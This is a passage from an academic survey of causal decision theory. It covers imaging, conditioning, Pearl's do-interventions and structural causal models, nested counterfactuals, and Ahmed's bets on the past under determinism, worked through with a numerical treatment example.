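Rabinowicz prefers a third answer, based on *centred* chances. In a world where the agent performs the act, the centred chance of whatever actually follows is 1. If the man is going to buy the armour, buying is worth 90 and going without would have been worth 33. If he isn't going to buy it, going without is worth 100 and buying would have been worth 57. He should therefore buy it if his credence that he will buy it exceeds 13/30. Rabinowicz admits that it seems strange for the rationality of an act to depend on how probable the agent thinks it is.

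His main criticism of Lewis is that the formula can be undefined. Suppose that a coin may or may not be flipped and that tendencies are centred. The world where it lands heads then has a tendency of 1 towards heads, the world where it lands tails has a tendency of 1 towards tails, and the world where it isn't flipped has a tendency of 1/2 towards each. No two of these worlds have the same tendencies. If a dependency hypothesis is a complete account of tendencies, as Lewis suggested, then the hypothesis that is true in the unflipped world is true nowhere else. The agent can't condition on that hypothesis together with a flip, because there is no world where both hold. In general, tendencies can be centred and the act performable under every hypothesis only if chance plays no part in the act's results.

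Lewis replied that tendencies are not centred. A fair coin that lands heads still had a 50 per cent chance of landing tails, so all three worlds share the same tendencies and the formula works. He kept centring for ordinary conditionals, so "if the coin were flipped, it would land heads" is true in the world where it does. Sobel had allowed that it might be reasonable to treat tendencies as both centred and chancy. Lewis's reduction makes that view incoherent, so Rabinowicz was not satisfied. Lewis's reply is adequate for ordinary decisions, since it matches how people normally talk about chance and gives the right value for a bet on a coin.

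### A remote control that signals the past

The reply works only if chance is the source of the trouble. Listwa (2018), in *The Faulty Signal Problem*, gives a counterexample that doesn't involve chance. Bill has a remote control with two buttons, A and B, that sends signals back in time. If the remote is working, pressing A sends the A-signal. If it has short-circuited, either button sends the B-signal. Bill gives little or no credence to pressing B without a short circuit.

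Suppose Bill presses A on a working remote. If he had pressed B instead, the remote would have short-circuited and sent the B-signal. Now start from the world where he presses B and the remote short-circuits. If he had pressed A there, the remote would still have been faulty and would have sent the B-signal. Moving from A to B and back therefore doesn't return to the starting world. Listwa calls this a counterfactual asymmetry.

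Because of this asymmetry, Lewis's formula gives no value for pressing B. In the world where Bill presses A on a sound remote, the dependency hypothesis K is that pressing A would send the A-signal and pressing B would lead to the short-circuit world. Every B-world is its own nearest B-world, so the only B-world where K could hold is the short-circuit world itself, but a different hypothesis holds there. There is therefore no world where K is true and Bill presses B, and V(B and K) is undefined. Imaging avoids this problem because it moves the probability of the sound-remote world to the short-circuit world.

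Lewis required agents to keep some credence in every possible combination of act and hypothesis, but that doesn't help when the combination is impossible. For the same reason, Listwa rejects the suggestion to treat conditional probability as basic. Philosophers introduced that approach to handle real possibilities with credence zero, and these combinations aren't possible.

The counterexample depends on how we judge nearness. One objection is that if Bill had pressed A, there would have been no short circuit, which would take us back to the first world and remove the asymmetry. Listwa answers that a deliberating agent should hold fixed everything that its act does not cause, and Bill believes that pressing A cannot repair the remote. The case also requires backward causation. Lewis thought backward causation was possible, so he couldn't dismiss the example for requiring it, but the weakness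 it reveals is unlikely to affect ordinary decisions.

### Averaging credences before and after supposing

Imaging and conditioning also differ in how they treat averages. Suppose two doctors discuss whether a woman would recover if she took a drug. One has a credence of 0.9 that she will take it and is certain that she will recover if she does. The other has a credence of 0.1 that she will take it and is certain that she will not recover if she does. If each doctor conditions on her taking the drug, their probabilities of recovery are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If they instead average their credences before conditioning, their average credence is 0.5 that she takes the drug and 0.45 that she takes it and recovers, so conditioning gives a probability of recovery of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

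The order matters because conditioning gives more weight to the optimist, who expected her to take the drug. This is reasonable if the doctors learn that she took it, since the optimist predicted this better. But if they are only working out what the drug would do, it is hard to see why the optimist's views on its effects should count nine times as much.

A rule *preserves mixtures* if averaging probabilities and then applying the rule gives the same result as applying the rule first and then averaging. Gärdenfors proved that general imaging does this. In his formula, each new probability is a sum of the old probabilities multiplied by fixed shares, so averaging the old ones averages the new ones. Conversely, for any finite set of worlds, every rule that preserves mixtures is a form of general imaging. Applying such a rule to an agent that is certain of one world gives the shares for that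 world. Any other set of credences is a weighted average of such certainties, so the shares determine what the rule does to it.

Bayesianized imaging fails the test. Pearl reports Joyce's observation that it violates a tacit assumption in Gärdenfors's proof. The assumption is presumably that the shares stay the same when the agent's credences change, which is not true when the credences determine the shares. If the two doctors count all the worlds where the woman takes the drug as equally near, Bayesianized imaging is the same as conditioning and gives 0.9 again. The dependence on credences also explains how conditioning can be a special case of Joyce's rule. *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000) reports that Lewis, Gärdenfors and others had shown that imaging and conditioning coincide only in trivial cases, but those results concern imaging with fixed shares.

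Bayesianized imaging preserves the average if the doctors agree on the recovery rates for each group of patients and disagree only about how common the illness is and who takes the treatment, because their shares are then the same. The failure arises when they disagree about the treatment's effect. They can then add a variable for which doctor is right, and count two worlds as near only if the same doctor is right in both. This is a sensible measure of nearness because the woman's taking the drug has no influence on which doctor is right. Each doctor's hypothesis keeps its probability of one half, and the probability of recovery is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An individual agent can usually make this repair, but a group that has only its members' average credences cannot, because the average doesn't show who believed what.

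### Supposing an act after learning of it

Imaging and conditioning give the same result if the agent first learns that it has performed the act. All its probability is then on worlds where it performs the act, so imaging on the act changes no credences. For example, once the patient has conditioned on taking the treatment, her credence in recovery is 0.593, and imaging on the treatment leaves it there. If she had not conditioned first, Bayesianized imaging would have given 0.815.

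Gibbard and Harper proved a version of this in 1978, and Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, draws out its consequences. The proof needs only that every world is nearer to itself than any other world is. In a world where the agent performs A, "if A were so, S would be so" is then true exactly when S is. The probability of the conditional given A is therefore the same as the probability of S given A:

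P(if A, would S | A) = P(S | A)

Lewis preferred conditionals about chances, such as "if the coin were flipped, the chance of heads would be one half". Fusco shows that the result holds for these conditionals too.

The result matters because of Andy Egan's 2007 objection to causal decision theory. In his example, Mary is thinking of shooting a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him, and she believes that a brain lesion causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She doubts that she has the lesion and that she will shoot. Suppose her credence in having it is 0.2, and she would shoot with probability 0.9 if she had it and 0.05 if she did not. Suppose also that people with the lesion always miss and others always hit. Her credence that she would hit if she shot is then 0.8, and causal decision theory favours shooting if a hit is as good as a miss is bad. But if she learned that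 she was shooting, her credence in having the lesion would rise to about 0.82, and she would expect to miss.

Egan thinks that Mary should not shoot, and that she should use the causal beliefs she would have after performing the act. This has some appeal, because agents normally do well to defer to their better-informed future selves. He also accepts that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The collapse result shows that his proposal, in this form, can't give both answers. The credences Mary would have after each act are just the conditional probabilities that evidential decision theory uses. An agent who follows the proposal doesn't shoot, but also takes one box, and our patient would refuse her treatment if she followed it.

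This doesn't refute a causal decision theorist who evaluates acts by present credences. The result concerns what happens after the agent has conditioned, and the theorist never told the agent to condition before choosing. Also, if the patient compared acts by the credences that would follow them, she would again attribute to the treatment a difference in illness that it doesn't cause. Fusco describes a reply along these lines, which treats the appeal to future credences as a new version of an argument that causal decision theorists had already rejected in Newcomb's problem.

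Fusco prefers the reply that agents should not update conditionals about chance by conditioning. She argues that learning that something "might" be so doesn't work by conditioning either, and that the same could be true of these conditionals. She proposes that an agent who performs an act should set its credence in each outcome to the chance it had expected the act to give that outcome. This blocks the collapse, but it also implies that the patient, after taking the treatment, should have a credence of 0.815 in recovery, even though she regards herself as typical and only 59.3 per cent of treated people recover. She would then pay too much for a bet on her own recovery. The reply that keeps ordinary conditioning for learning and uses imaging only for choosing avoids this problem.

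### The devil's game

The obvious source for imaging's selection function is our judgements about what would happen if things were different. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that relying on these judgements is dangerous. On some theories of conditionals, including Lewis's and Williams's own, the sentence "if we flipped a fair coin a billion times, it would not land heads every time" is simply true when nobody flips the coin, even though there is a tiny chance of a billion heads.

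Suppose the devil offers a game. The player flips the coin a billion times, goes to hell if every flip lands heads, and otherwise gets two sweets. Anyone who declines gets one sweet. An agent that takes its selection function from these theories assigns hell zero probability when it supposes that it plays, so it plays for the extra sweet. An agent that weighs outcomes by their chances assigns hell a tiny probability, so it declines if hell is bad enough.

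With a billion flips, hell would have to be infinitely bad, or at least worse than losing about 2 to the power of a billion sweets, and many people distrust their intuitions about such numbers. But Williams also cites cases from John Hawthorne in which the same theories make an agent certain that something would happen even though its chance is only 1/3. If the other outcome is terrible, an imaging agent can enter a game that it knows will probably end badly.

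The objection is convincing against a selection function that comes from everyday conditionals, but it less clearly applies to the imaging theories people have defended. Sobel takes the shares from chances, which gives hell its small probability. As Gallow explains, Joyce requires the imaged probability of an outcome to be at least the chance the agent expects the outcome would have if the agent performed the act, and at most one minus the expected chance that the outcome would not happen. When it is settled what the chances would be, as with a fair coin, the two limits are equal and the imaged probability must match the expected chance. Williams predicts that similar objections will arise wherever imaged probabilities and expected chances differ, and an imaging theorist who accepts Joyce's limits has already conceded most of this point.

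## Replacing the mechanism behind the act: intervention

*Intervention* relies on a model of how the system works, whereas imaging requires the agent to judge which worlds are nearest. To suppose an act, the agent replaces the part of the model that normally determines it, leaves the rest unchanged, and calculates what follows.

Intervention needs a *structural causal model*. The model's background variables get their values from outside it. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its parents in the causal graph and some background variables. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, assumes that the background variables are independent of one another and that the graph has no loops. Without loops, the equations have one solution for each setting of the background variables.

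The patient's case needs three background variables, U_Z, U_X and U_Y, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The equations are:

- Illness: she is ill if U_Z is below 0.3.
- Treatment: if ill, she takes the treatment if U_X is below 0.9, and if well, she takes it if U_X is below 0.1.
- Recovery: she recovers if U_Y is below the recovery probability for her illness and treatment status, which is 0.5, 0.3, 0.95 or 0.9.

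These equations reproduce her eight credences. To evaluate do(X = x), meaning an intervention that sets X to x, the agent follows three steps:

1. Remove the equation for X.
2. Write X = x in its place.
3. Recompute all the other variables from their own equations, with the same background values.

Suppose the background values are U_Z = 0.6, U_X = 0.4 and U_Y = 0.92. The patient is well, goes untreated and does not recover, because 0.92 is above 0.9. Under do(X = treated) she is still well, because the intervention leaves the illness equation unchanged. She now takes the treatment whatever U_X is, and she recovers, because 0.92 is below 0.95.

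Over all the background values, the probability that she is ill is 0.3 whichever act she supposes. The probability of recovery is therefore 0.815 with treatment and 0.72 without it, the same as under Bayesianized imaging. So she should take the treatment, whereas conditioning led to the opposite conclusion.

The third step matters when an act works through other variables. In De Lara's example, gender influences a job applicant's work experience, and both influence the applicant's score. Suppose that being a man adds 2 points of experience, that each point of experience adds 1 point to the score, and that men score 1 point more than women of equal experience. An intervention on gender then changes the score by 3 points, 1 directly and 2 through experience. An analyst who compares men and women of equal experience finds only the 1-point difference. That may be the right figure for judging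 whether the scoring is fair, but an agent choosing an act will usually want the total effect.

### The do formula

An agent that has the causal graph and its credences can do without the equations. Each of the patient's eight credences is a product of three factors, one each for illness, treatment and recovery. An intervention on treatment removes the treatment factor. Pearl gets the new probability of each remaining world by dividing out that factor:

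P(w | do(X = x)) = P(w) / P(x | parents of X), if X = x in w

P(w | do(X = x)) = 0, if X has any other value in w

The parents take the values that they have in w. In the patient's case the only parent of treatment is illness.

| World | Credence | Divided by | Probability after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ill, treated, recovers | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| ill, treated, does not recover | 0.135 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
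| well, treated, recovers | 0.0665 | 0.1 | 0.665 |
| well, treated, does not recover | 0.0035 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| ill, untreated, recovers | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| ill, untreated, does not recover | 0.021 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| well, untreated, recovers | 0.567 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| well, untreated, does not recover | 0.063 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

The upper four rows are for do(X = treated) and the lower four for do(X = untreated), and each group sums to one. Conditioning on treatment would divide the credences of all four treated worlds by 0.34. The do formula instead multiplies the credences of treated worlds by ten where the person is well and hardly changes them where the person is ill, which corrects for how rarely well people take the treatment. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

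Pearl shows that an intervention on X changes the probabilities of X's descendants only. He also shows that if an agent knows the values of X and of X's parents, the probabilities of the other variables are the same whether X got its value from an intervention or in the usual way. A patient who knew that she was ill would therefore get 0.5 for treatment and 0.3 for no treatment under either rule.

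This also explains why the tickle defence worked for the patient who could detect an urge to take the treatment. The urge was the only parent of treatment, and she knew its value, so conditioning on the act gave her the same numbers as intervening on it. If she can't tell whether she has the urge, she can average the recovery rates for treatment, 0.579 with the urge and 0.933 without it, using weights of 1/3 and 2/3 because one patient in three has the urge. The result is 0.815 again, and the rates for no treatment average 0.72. So an agent that intervenes gets the benefit of the tickle defence without introspecting, though it has to trust its causal graph.

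Like Bayesianized imaging, the formula can fail for acts of credence zero. If every ill person took the treatment, the formula would divide zero by zero for worlds where the patient is ill and untreated. The recovery equation still gives a recovery rate of 0.3 for these worlds, so an agent that knows the mechanism can evaluate the act.

Pearl restricts the formula to credences that are a product of one factor for each variable, as they are before the agent has made any particular observation. If the patient has already learned something that depends on her act, her credences may no longer have this form.

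### Why intervention is a kind of imaging

In 2017 Pearl showed that the do formula is what Bayesianized imaging gives for one particular choice of nearest worlds. Let X be the act, Z the unaffected variables and Y the variables that the act may affect. The proof needs two provisions:

- Worlds with the same history count as equally near, where a world's history is its values for Z. The probability of an excluded world therefore moves only to remaining worlds that share its Z.
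- Equally near worlds receive probability in proportion to their credences.

We can follow the probability that moves to a remaining world in which X = x*, Y = y and Z = z. The numbers are for the world in which the patient is well, takes the treatment and recovers.

1. The excluded worlds that share its history have a total credence of P(z)(1 − P(x* | z)). This is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
2. Its share of that probability is its credence divided by the credence of all the remaining worlds with the same history, P(x*, y, z) / P(x*, z) = P(y | x*, z). This is 0.0665 / 0.07 = 0.95.
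3. It therefore gains P(y | x*, z)P(z)(1 − P(x* | z)), which equals P(y | x*, z)P(z) − P(x*, y, z). This is 0.63 × 0.95 = 0.5985.
4. Adding its original credence, P(x*, y, z), leaves P(y | x*, z)P(z), which equals P(x*, y, z) / P(x* | z). This is 0.5985 + 0.0665 = 0.665.

The final expression differs from the do formula only in its divisor, which is the probability of the act given all the unaffected variables rather than given the act's parents alone. The two divisors are equal if the model satisfies the *causal Markov condition*, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Huber notes that a loop-free model satisfies this condition whenever the background variables are independent.

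Both provisions are necessary. The delta rule counted recovery as part of what makes worlds similar, which violated the provision about history and left the patient indifferent. Equal shares violated the provision about proportions and led her to refuse the treatment.

Pearl defends the provision about history by measuring the distance between two worlds by how many changes to mechanisms it would take to get from one to the other, rather than by how alike they look. Making a well patient take the treatment requires one change, to the treatment equation, and making her ill as well requires another.

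The provision about proportions is easy to defend for an act like the patient's. Among well people who take the treatment, 95 per cent recover. By assumption, the same recovery mechanism would operate on well people who don't take it if they did, so 95 per cent of their probability should go to recovery too.

Pearl thinks the identity gives imaging a basis in decision-making and gives the do formula a basis in imaging. The second basis is weaker than it looks, because the agent has to know which variables the act leaves unaffected before it can say which worlds are nearest, and it learns this from the causal graph. Lewis hoped to explain causation in terms of what would happen in the nearest worlds, but Pearl's measure of nearness can't be used for that because it already relies on causal knowledge. An agent that only wants to choose well loses little by this, and it gets a definite selection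 function in place of the nearly unconstrained one that Pearl complained about.

### Moving probability singly or in a pool

Pearl points out that nobody can tell whether an intervention pools the excluded probability, as conditioning does, or moves it world by world, as imaging does. This is because all excluded worlds with the same history split their probability in the same way.

Supposing treatment excludes two worlds in which the patient is well, with credences of 0.567 and 0.063. If 95 per cent of each world's probability moves separately to the treated world in which she recovers, that world gains 0.53865 + 0.05985 = 0.5985. Pooling the two probabilities first and moving 95 per cent of the total, 0.63, gives the same gain.

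Intervening is therefore the same as conditioning separately within each history while keeping each history's total probability fixed. The patient conditions on treatment separately among the worlds where she is ill and the worlds where she is well, and keeps their total probabilities at 0.3 and 0.7.

To find out whether each excluded world's probability moves separately or is pooled with that of the others, we would have to exclude a single world and see where its probability went. We would suppose only that things are not exactly as they are in that world, which leaves several values open for each variable. The do operator cannot express this supposition because it sets each variable to one definite value.

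### One destination for each background

The ties between nearest worlds disappear if the description of a world includes the background variables. Huber shows that for each setting of these variables, the equations have exactly one solution both before and after the intervention. The intervention moves all the probability of the old solution to the new one. This is Lewis's original form of imaging, in which each world has a single nearest world, so its probability doesn't have to be divided.

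In the patient's model, the well, untreated people who recover have a U_Y below 0.9, so all of them would also have recovered with treatment. Those who don't recover have a U_Y between 0.9 and 1, and half of them would have recovered with treatment. The probability that moves to the world where well people are treated and recover is therefore 0.567 + 0.0315 = 0.5985, the same total as before. In Pearl's derivation, 95 per cent of the probability of each untreated world moved there, whereas here all of it moves from the world where they recover and half from the world where they don't.

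A different model gives the same eight credences and the same effects for both interventions. In this second model, recovery depends on two independent background variables, one that matters only if the patient takes the treatment and one that matters only if she doesn't. A well person who goes untreated and fails to recover would have had a 95 per cent chance of recovery with treatment, compared with 50 per cent in the first model. The probability that the treatment makes a difference to a person's outcome is 0.095 in the first model and 0.248 in the second. Pearl accepts that such probabilities depend on the underlying mechanism.

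The patient can ignore the difference between the models because her decision depends only on the totals, 0.815 and 0.72, which both models give. The difference would matter to someone who knew how she had fared without the treatment and wanted to know whether the treatment would have saved her.

### The intervention as an event

As in the barometer example, an agent can reproduce an intervention by conditioning if it adds a variable to the model. Pearl gives the act X an extra parent, F, whose value is either "idle" or do(x) for some possible value x of X. X follows its usual equation when F is idle, but when F is do(x), X takes the value x whatever values its other parents have. Conditioning on F being idle gives the agent's original credences, and conditioning on F = do(x) gives the same result as the do formula.

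Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.9 that F is idle and 0.05 in each of the two interventions. Conditioning on F = do(treated) leaves her probability of illness at 0.3 and puts recovery at 0.815. Any other positive credence in that intervention would give the same result. But if she conditions only on taking the treatment, her probability of illness rises to about 0.72 and recovery is at about 0.62, because most people who take the treatment do so without an intervention.

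Vassend reports the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's warning that, despite the notation, P(y | do(x)) is not really a conditional probability, because the original set of worlds contains no event do(x). Adding F enlarges the set to include such an event.

F and illness are separate causes of treatment, so F gives no information about illness as long as the patient knows nothing about whether she will take the treatment or about anything that taking it affects. Such knowledge would connect F and illness, just as knowing Muggsy's height connected his two genetic conditions in Stern's smoking example.

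### One rule of choice with two descriptions of the act

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour used this construction to reinterpret the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. On their view, both kinds of theorist can maximise conditional expected utility, but an evidential decision theorist conditions on the act, while a causal decision theorist conditions on an intervention to perform it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, but an intervention to take one box is not. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives the same values as imaging, with two-boxing ahead by $1,000.

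Stern thinks the most celebrated reason for using causal models in decision theory is that they allow an agent to reach the causal theorist's verdicts while still choosing the option that is evidence for the best outcome.

Huber goes further and concludes that Meek and Glymour's causal decision theory is a species of evidential decision theory. He constructs the proposition that everything that would be true if someone set X to x by intervention is true, and he shows that conditioning on it gives the do probabilities. This proposition implies that X = x but contains more information. Huber argues that an agent should condition on its total evidence, which normally includes the information that it alone brings about the act. The calculation requires that learning of an intervention gives no evidence about the background variables, and F relies on the same condition.

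The mathematics doesn't settle whether an agent may regard its own choice as an intervention. Our patient regards herself as typical, which in the model means believing that F is idle. If she conditions on all her beliefs and on taking the treatment, she gets 0.593. To get 0.815, she has to suppose, at least for the purpose of choosing, that her choice doesn't depend on her illness in the usual way. A committed evidential decision theorist has no reason to suppose this, so the old disagreement remains, but it is now about which event to condition on.

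Hitchcock defends what he calls "causal decision metatheory". Stern describes this as the thesis that we should use causal models to make explicit both our assumptions about the causal structure of a decision problem and the question we are asking. In the patient's case, 0.593 is how likely she should think recovery is if she learns that a typical person like her has taken the treatment, and 0.815 is how likely recovery would be if she took it whether or not she was ill. The approach doesn't determine which number should guide her, but it makes the two harder to confuse. The second is the better guide if she wants to know what the treatment will do for her.

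Stern has extended the theory to agents who don't know which causal graph is correct and therefore divide their credence among several, beginning with *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016). Suppose the patient gives some credence to the reversed graph, in which the treatment causes the illness. Treatment has no parents on that graph, so intervening on it is the same as conditioning on it, and the values are again 0.593 for treatment and 0.873 for no treatment. If her credence in the reversed graph is 0.2, the averages are about 0.771 and 0.751. She should refuse the treatment once that credence exceeds about 0.25. Huber objects that the theory's recommendation can depend on how the agent divides up the possible states of the world. He prefers to let each world have its own causal laws, which yields a formula that doesn't depend on the division.

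Evidence about the act itself causes a further difficulty. Suppose someone who is usually right has told the patient that she will take the treatment. Illness and an intervention would each explain why she takes it, so evidence for one is now evidence against the other, as with Muggsy's two conditions. Conditioning on F = do(treated) then changes her probability of illness, although the treatment still has no influence on whether she is ill. Stern calls such choices exotic. He argues that interventionists can keep their verdicts only by updating on such evidence in a new way, and that this is principled only if they also change their conception of choice.

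### When it is better to do nothing

Vassend argues for intervention without relying on Newcomb's problem. Suppose a computer usually works well but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and its owner knows nothing about computers. It seems best to leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work and tampering will make it less likely to work. Vassend argues that evidential decision theory can't accept both reasons at once.

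His formal example is a finely tuned system that works only if a component X is in the same state as another variable, U. The two states of U are about equally likely, and X usually adjusts to match. Suppose they match 95 per cent of the time, so the system works with probability 0.95. If someone forces X into either state, X no longer follows U, and the system works with probability about 0.5. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that interfering lowers the probability that the system works, while doing nothing leaves it at 0.95.

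An evidential decision theorist's overall credence that the system works is an average of her credences given each act, weighted by how likely she thinks each act is. If she thinks she might interfere, and interfering is bad for the system, then her credence given doing nothing must be higher than her overall credence. With a 10 per cent chance of interfering, her overall credence is 0.905, and conditioning on doing nothing raises it to 0.95. So she can't say that doing nothing makes no difference. Conditioning on U, as the tickle defence conditions on an urge, doesn't help, because her credence given each state of U is also a weighted average over the acts.

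Vassend considers the objection that evidential decision theory only has to specify which conditional probabilities matter, not how an agent justifies them. He replies that the difference between the theories would vanish if an agent could justify its probabilities in any way it liked. He adds that people often make such decisions without precise probabilities, so they have only the inference to rely on. He also says that a complete theory of rational action should both identify the better act and explain why it is better.

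The argument is less damaging than it seems, because the evidential theorist still chooses correctly. She compares 0.95 with 0.5 and leaves the system alone. She can also keep the intuition that doing nothing makes no difference if she chooses a different baseline. The probability of 0.95 describes the system when nobody interferes, so in Pearl's notation it is already conditional on F being idle. Doing nothing leaves that probability unchanged for either theorist. If the causal theorist's baseline also allowed for the chance that he might interfere, it would be 0.905 for him too, and doing nothing would no longer match it. Vassend could plausibly answer that choosing a baseline is itself causal reasoning. But this shows only that the evidential theorist has borrowed a causal idea to explain her choice, and doesn't show that she can't make the inference.

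### Intervening twice

Intervening can differ from moving to the nearest world when one supposition comes inside another, as Briggs (2012) found in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, although Pearl's identity might suggest that the two always match. Briggs extended the causal-model account of counterfactuals to sentences such as "if A were so, then if B were so, C would be so". To evaluate one, we intervene to make A true, intervene on the resulting model to make B true, and check whether C holds.

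The example is a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals to two executioners, X and Y. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. In fact the court gives the order, both executioners fire and the prisoner dies. Now consider this argument:

1. If X had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died.
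2. X fired.
3. So if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died.

The conclusion is false, because without a signal neither executioner would have fired. But the first premise is true on this account, because intervening to make X fire replaces the equation that makes X follow the captain. If we then remove the signal, Y does not fire but X still does. So the account makes *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", invalid.

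In the nearest-world theories of Lewis and Stalnaker, this can't happen. X did fire, so the nearest world in which X fires is the actual one, and supposing that X fired should change nothing. An intervention that sets a variable to the value it already has leaves every value unchanged, but it replaces the variable's mechanism, which can affect the result of a later supposition. Modus ponens can fail only when the consequent contains another conditional, so Pearl's identity, which concerns the values that variables take after one supposition, still holds. An agent has to be more careful when it supposes one act and then asks what a change further upstream would do, because the act will no longer respond to that change.

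Briggs also found that replacing the "if" part of a counterfactual with a logically equivalent sentence can change whether the counterfactual is true. "X fires" is equivalent to "X and Y both fire, or X fires and Y does not". If X had fired, Y would have fired, since Y follows the captain. But one of the interventions for the longer sentence stops Y from firing, so "if X and Y had both fired, or X had fired and Y had not, Y would have fired" is false. In a nearest-world theory, swapping the two sentences makes no difference because they are true in exactly the same worlds.

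Stern responds by revising the nearest-world theory. He thinks the failure of modus ponens is tolerable, but that it is absurd for a world not to be among the nearest to itself. He starts from Vann McGee's 1985 account, in which successive suppositions accumulate. To evaluate the premise about the firing squad, we look for the nearest worlds where X fires and the captain doesn't signal. The actual world isn't one of these, so the premise can be true even if the actual world is among the nearest to itself. McGee's account also requires "if A, then if B, C" to mean the same as "if A and B, C", which fails when A and B conflict. "If the captain had not signalled, then if he had signalled, the prisoner would have died" is true on Briggs's method, because the later intervention overrides the earlier one, but it is false if the two suppositions are swapped. Stern therefore develops a variant that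 gives up this equivalence as well as modus ponens.

In *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Vandenburgh keeps modus ponens by redefining intervention. An intervention makes as few changes to the values of background variables as the supposition requires, and leaves every equation in place. Supposing something that is already true therefore changes nothing. The new definition also gives natural results for sentences that reason from effects to causes, such as "if the grass were wet, it must have rained".

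It is a poor rule for choosing acts unless the agent restricts which background variables may change. The patient with background values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.92 is well and untreated. Lowering U_X to 0.05 would make her take the treatment, but so would lowering U_Z to 0.2, because she would then be ill, and an ill person with a U_X of 0.4 takes it. Both changes are minimal, so "if she took the treatment, she would still be well" is false on this account. Vandenburgh argues that the approach can reproduce many of Pearl's predictions, but here it does so only if the patient allows changes to U_X and rules out changes to U_Z. She would already need to know that her act has no influence on her illness, and replacing the treatment equation uses that knowledge directly.

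## Choosing what the supposed act leaves fixed

The patient's treatment equation and the background values together determine what she does, so to suppose an act she doesn't perform, she has to change either the equation or a background value. She can safely replace the equation, because nothing she cares about depends on it. In other decisions, the payoff depends on facts that cannot all stay fixed, so a causal decision theorist has to say which ones to give up.

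### The past or the laws

Determinism is the thesis that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time settle everything else that happens. Suppose it is true, and an agent keeps its arm down. No possible world has the same past, obeys the same laws and contains a raised arm. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents the difficulty as four claims that look true but cannot all be true. If the agent had chosen differently:

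1. Nothing would have broken a law of nature.
2. The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. Something would have been different.
4. Whatever follows from things that would have been so would also have been so.

Lewis gave up the first claim in 1979. His nearest worlds match the actual past until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the laws, which he called a miracle, brings the act about. Cian Dorr gives up the second. His nearest worlds obey the actual laws, but their histories differ from ours all the way back, perhaps only microscopically. Both answers conflict with the idea that a supposition should keep fixed whatever the act does not influence, since a choice influences neither the laws nor the distant past. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the problem to logic, because an agent may have no control over either of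 two facts that together imply what it will do.

If the agent keeps the past fixed, the probability of a world ruled out by the supposed act moves to a world with the same history and a miracle. If the agent keeps the laws fixed, that probability moves to a lawful world with a slightly different history. The choice rarely affects a decision, because people seldom care about microscopic differences in the past or one tiny miracle.

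### A bet on what the past required

Arif Ahmed devised a bet that makes people care. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, calls it Betting on the Past. The agent must either raise its arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the laws that actually hold, requires the arm to stay down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the payoffs:

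| Act | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

The agent is certain of determinism, so it is certain that P is true if and only if it keeps its arm down. Raising the arm will therefore lose $1 and keeping it down will win $1. But whether P is true or false, raising the arm pays $9 more than keeping it down.

If the agent thinks it equally likely to raise its arm or keep it down, it has a credence of 0.5 in "down, P true" and 0.5 in "raised, P false", and none in the other two combinations. When it supposes raising its arm and keeps the past fixed, the 0.5 on "down, P true" moves to "raised, P true", where it wins $10. Raising the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50. When it supposes keeping its arm down, the other 0.5 moves to "down, P false", where it loses $10, so this act is worth −$4.50. For any credence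 p in P, raising the arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10. The agent therefore always raises its arm, and it always loses because P is false whenever it does so. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory "stands refuted".

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem also expects to do badly, but if the predictor is sometimes wrong, some people take both boxes and find the million. In Ahmed's case, nobody can raise an arm and win the $10 unless the laws fail, and the agent is certain they won't.

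Keeping the laws fixed gives the right answer here. The 0.5 on "down, P true" moves to "raised, P false", so raising the arm is worth −$1. But Kment rewords the bet so that keeping the laws fixed fails too. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, would require the arm to stay down given the state the universe actually had yesterday. A rule that keeps the laws fixed also keeps this proposition fixed, so the values are again 11p − 1 and 11p − 10.

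Ahmed also describes a bet on the laws themselves. The agent must affirm or deny a deterministic theory L, and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose its credence in L is 0.9, and it is equally likely to affirm or deny L whether or not L is true. It should obviously affirm L. But if it keeps the past fixed when it supposes an act, then in every world where L is true, L would have been false if the agent had acted otherwise. An agent that affirms L in such a world would therefore also have been right to deny it, and one that denies L would also have been wrong to affirm it. If we assume that L stays false where it is already false, affirming L has an expected payoff of 0.45 and denying it has an expected payoff of 0.55.

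### Keeping the past and the laws in separate models

Gallow gives up the fourth claim. On this account, a causal model is correct only if its variables could take any combination of values. A model with the act and whether a miracle occurs meets this condition. Because the act does not influence miracles, the model makes it true that if the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle. Another model, with the act and the initial conditions, makes it true that the initial conditions would have been the same. The actual initial conditions and the absence of miracles leave only one possible act, so no correct model contains all three variables. The semantics therefore holds both facts fixed, but only in separate calculations.

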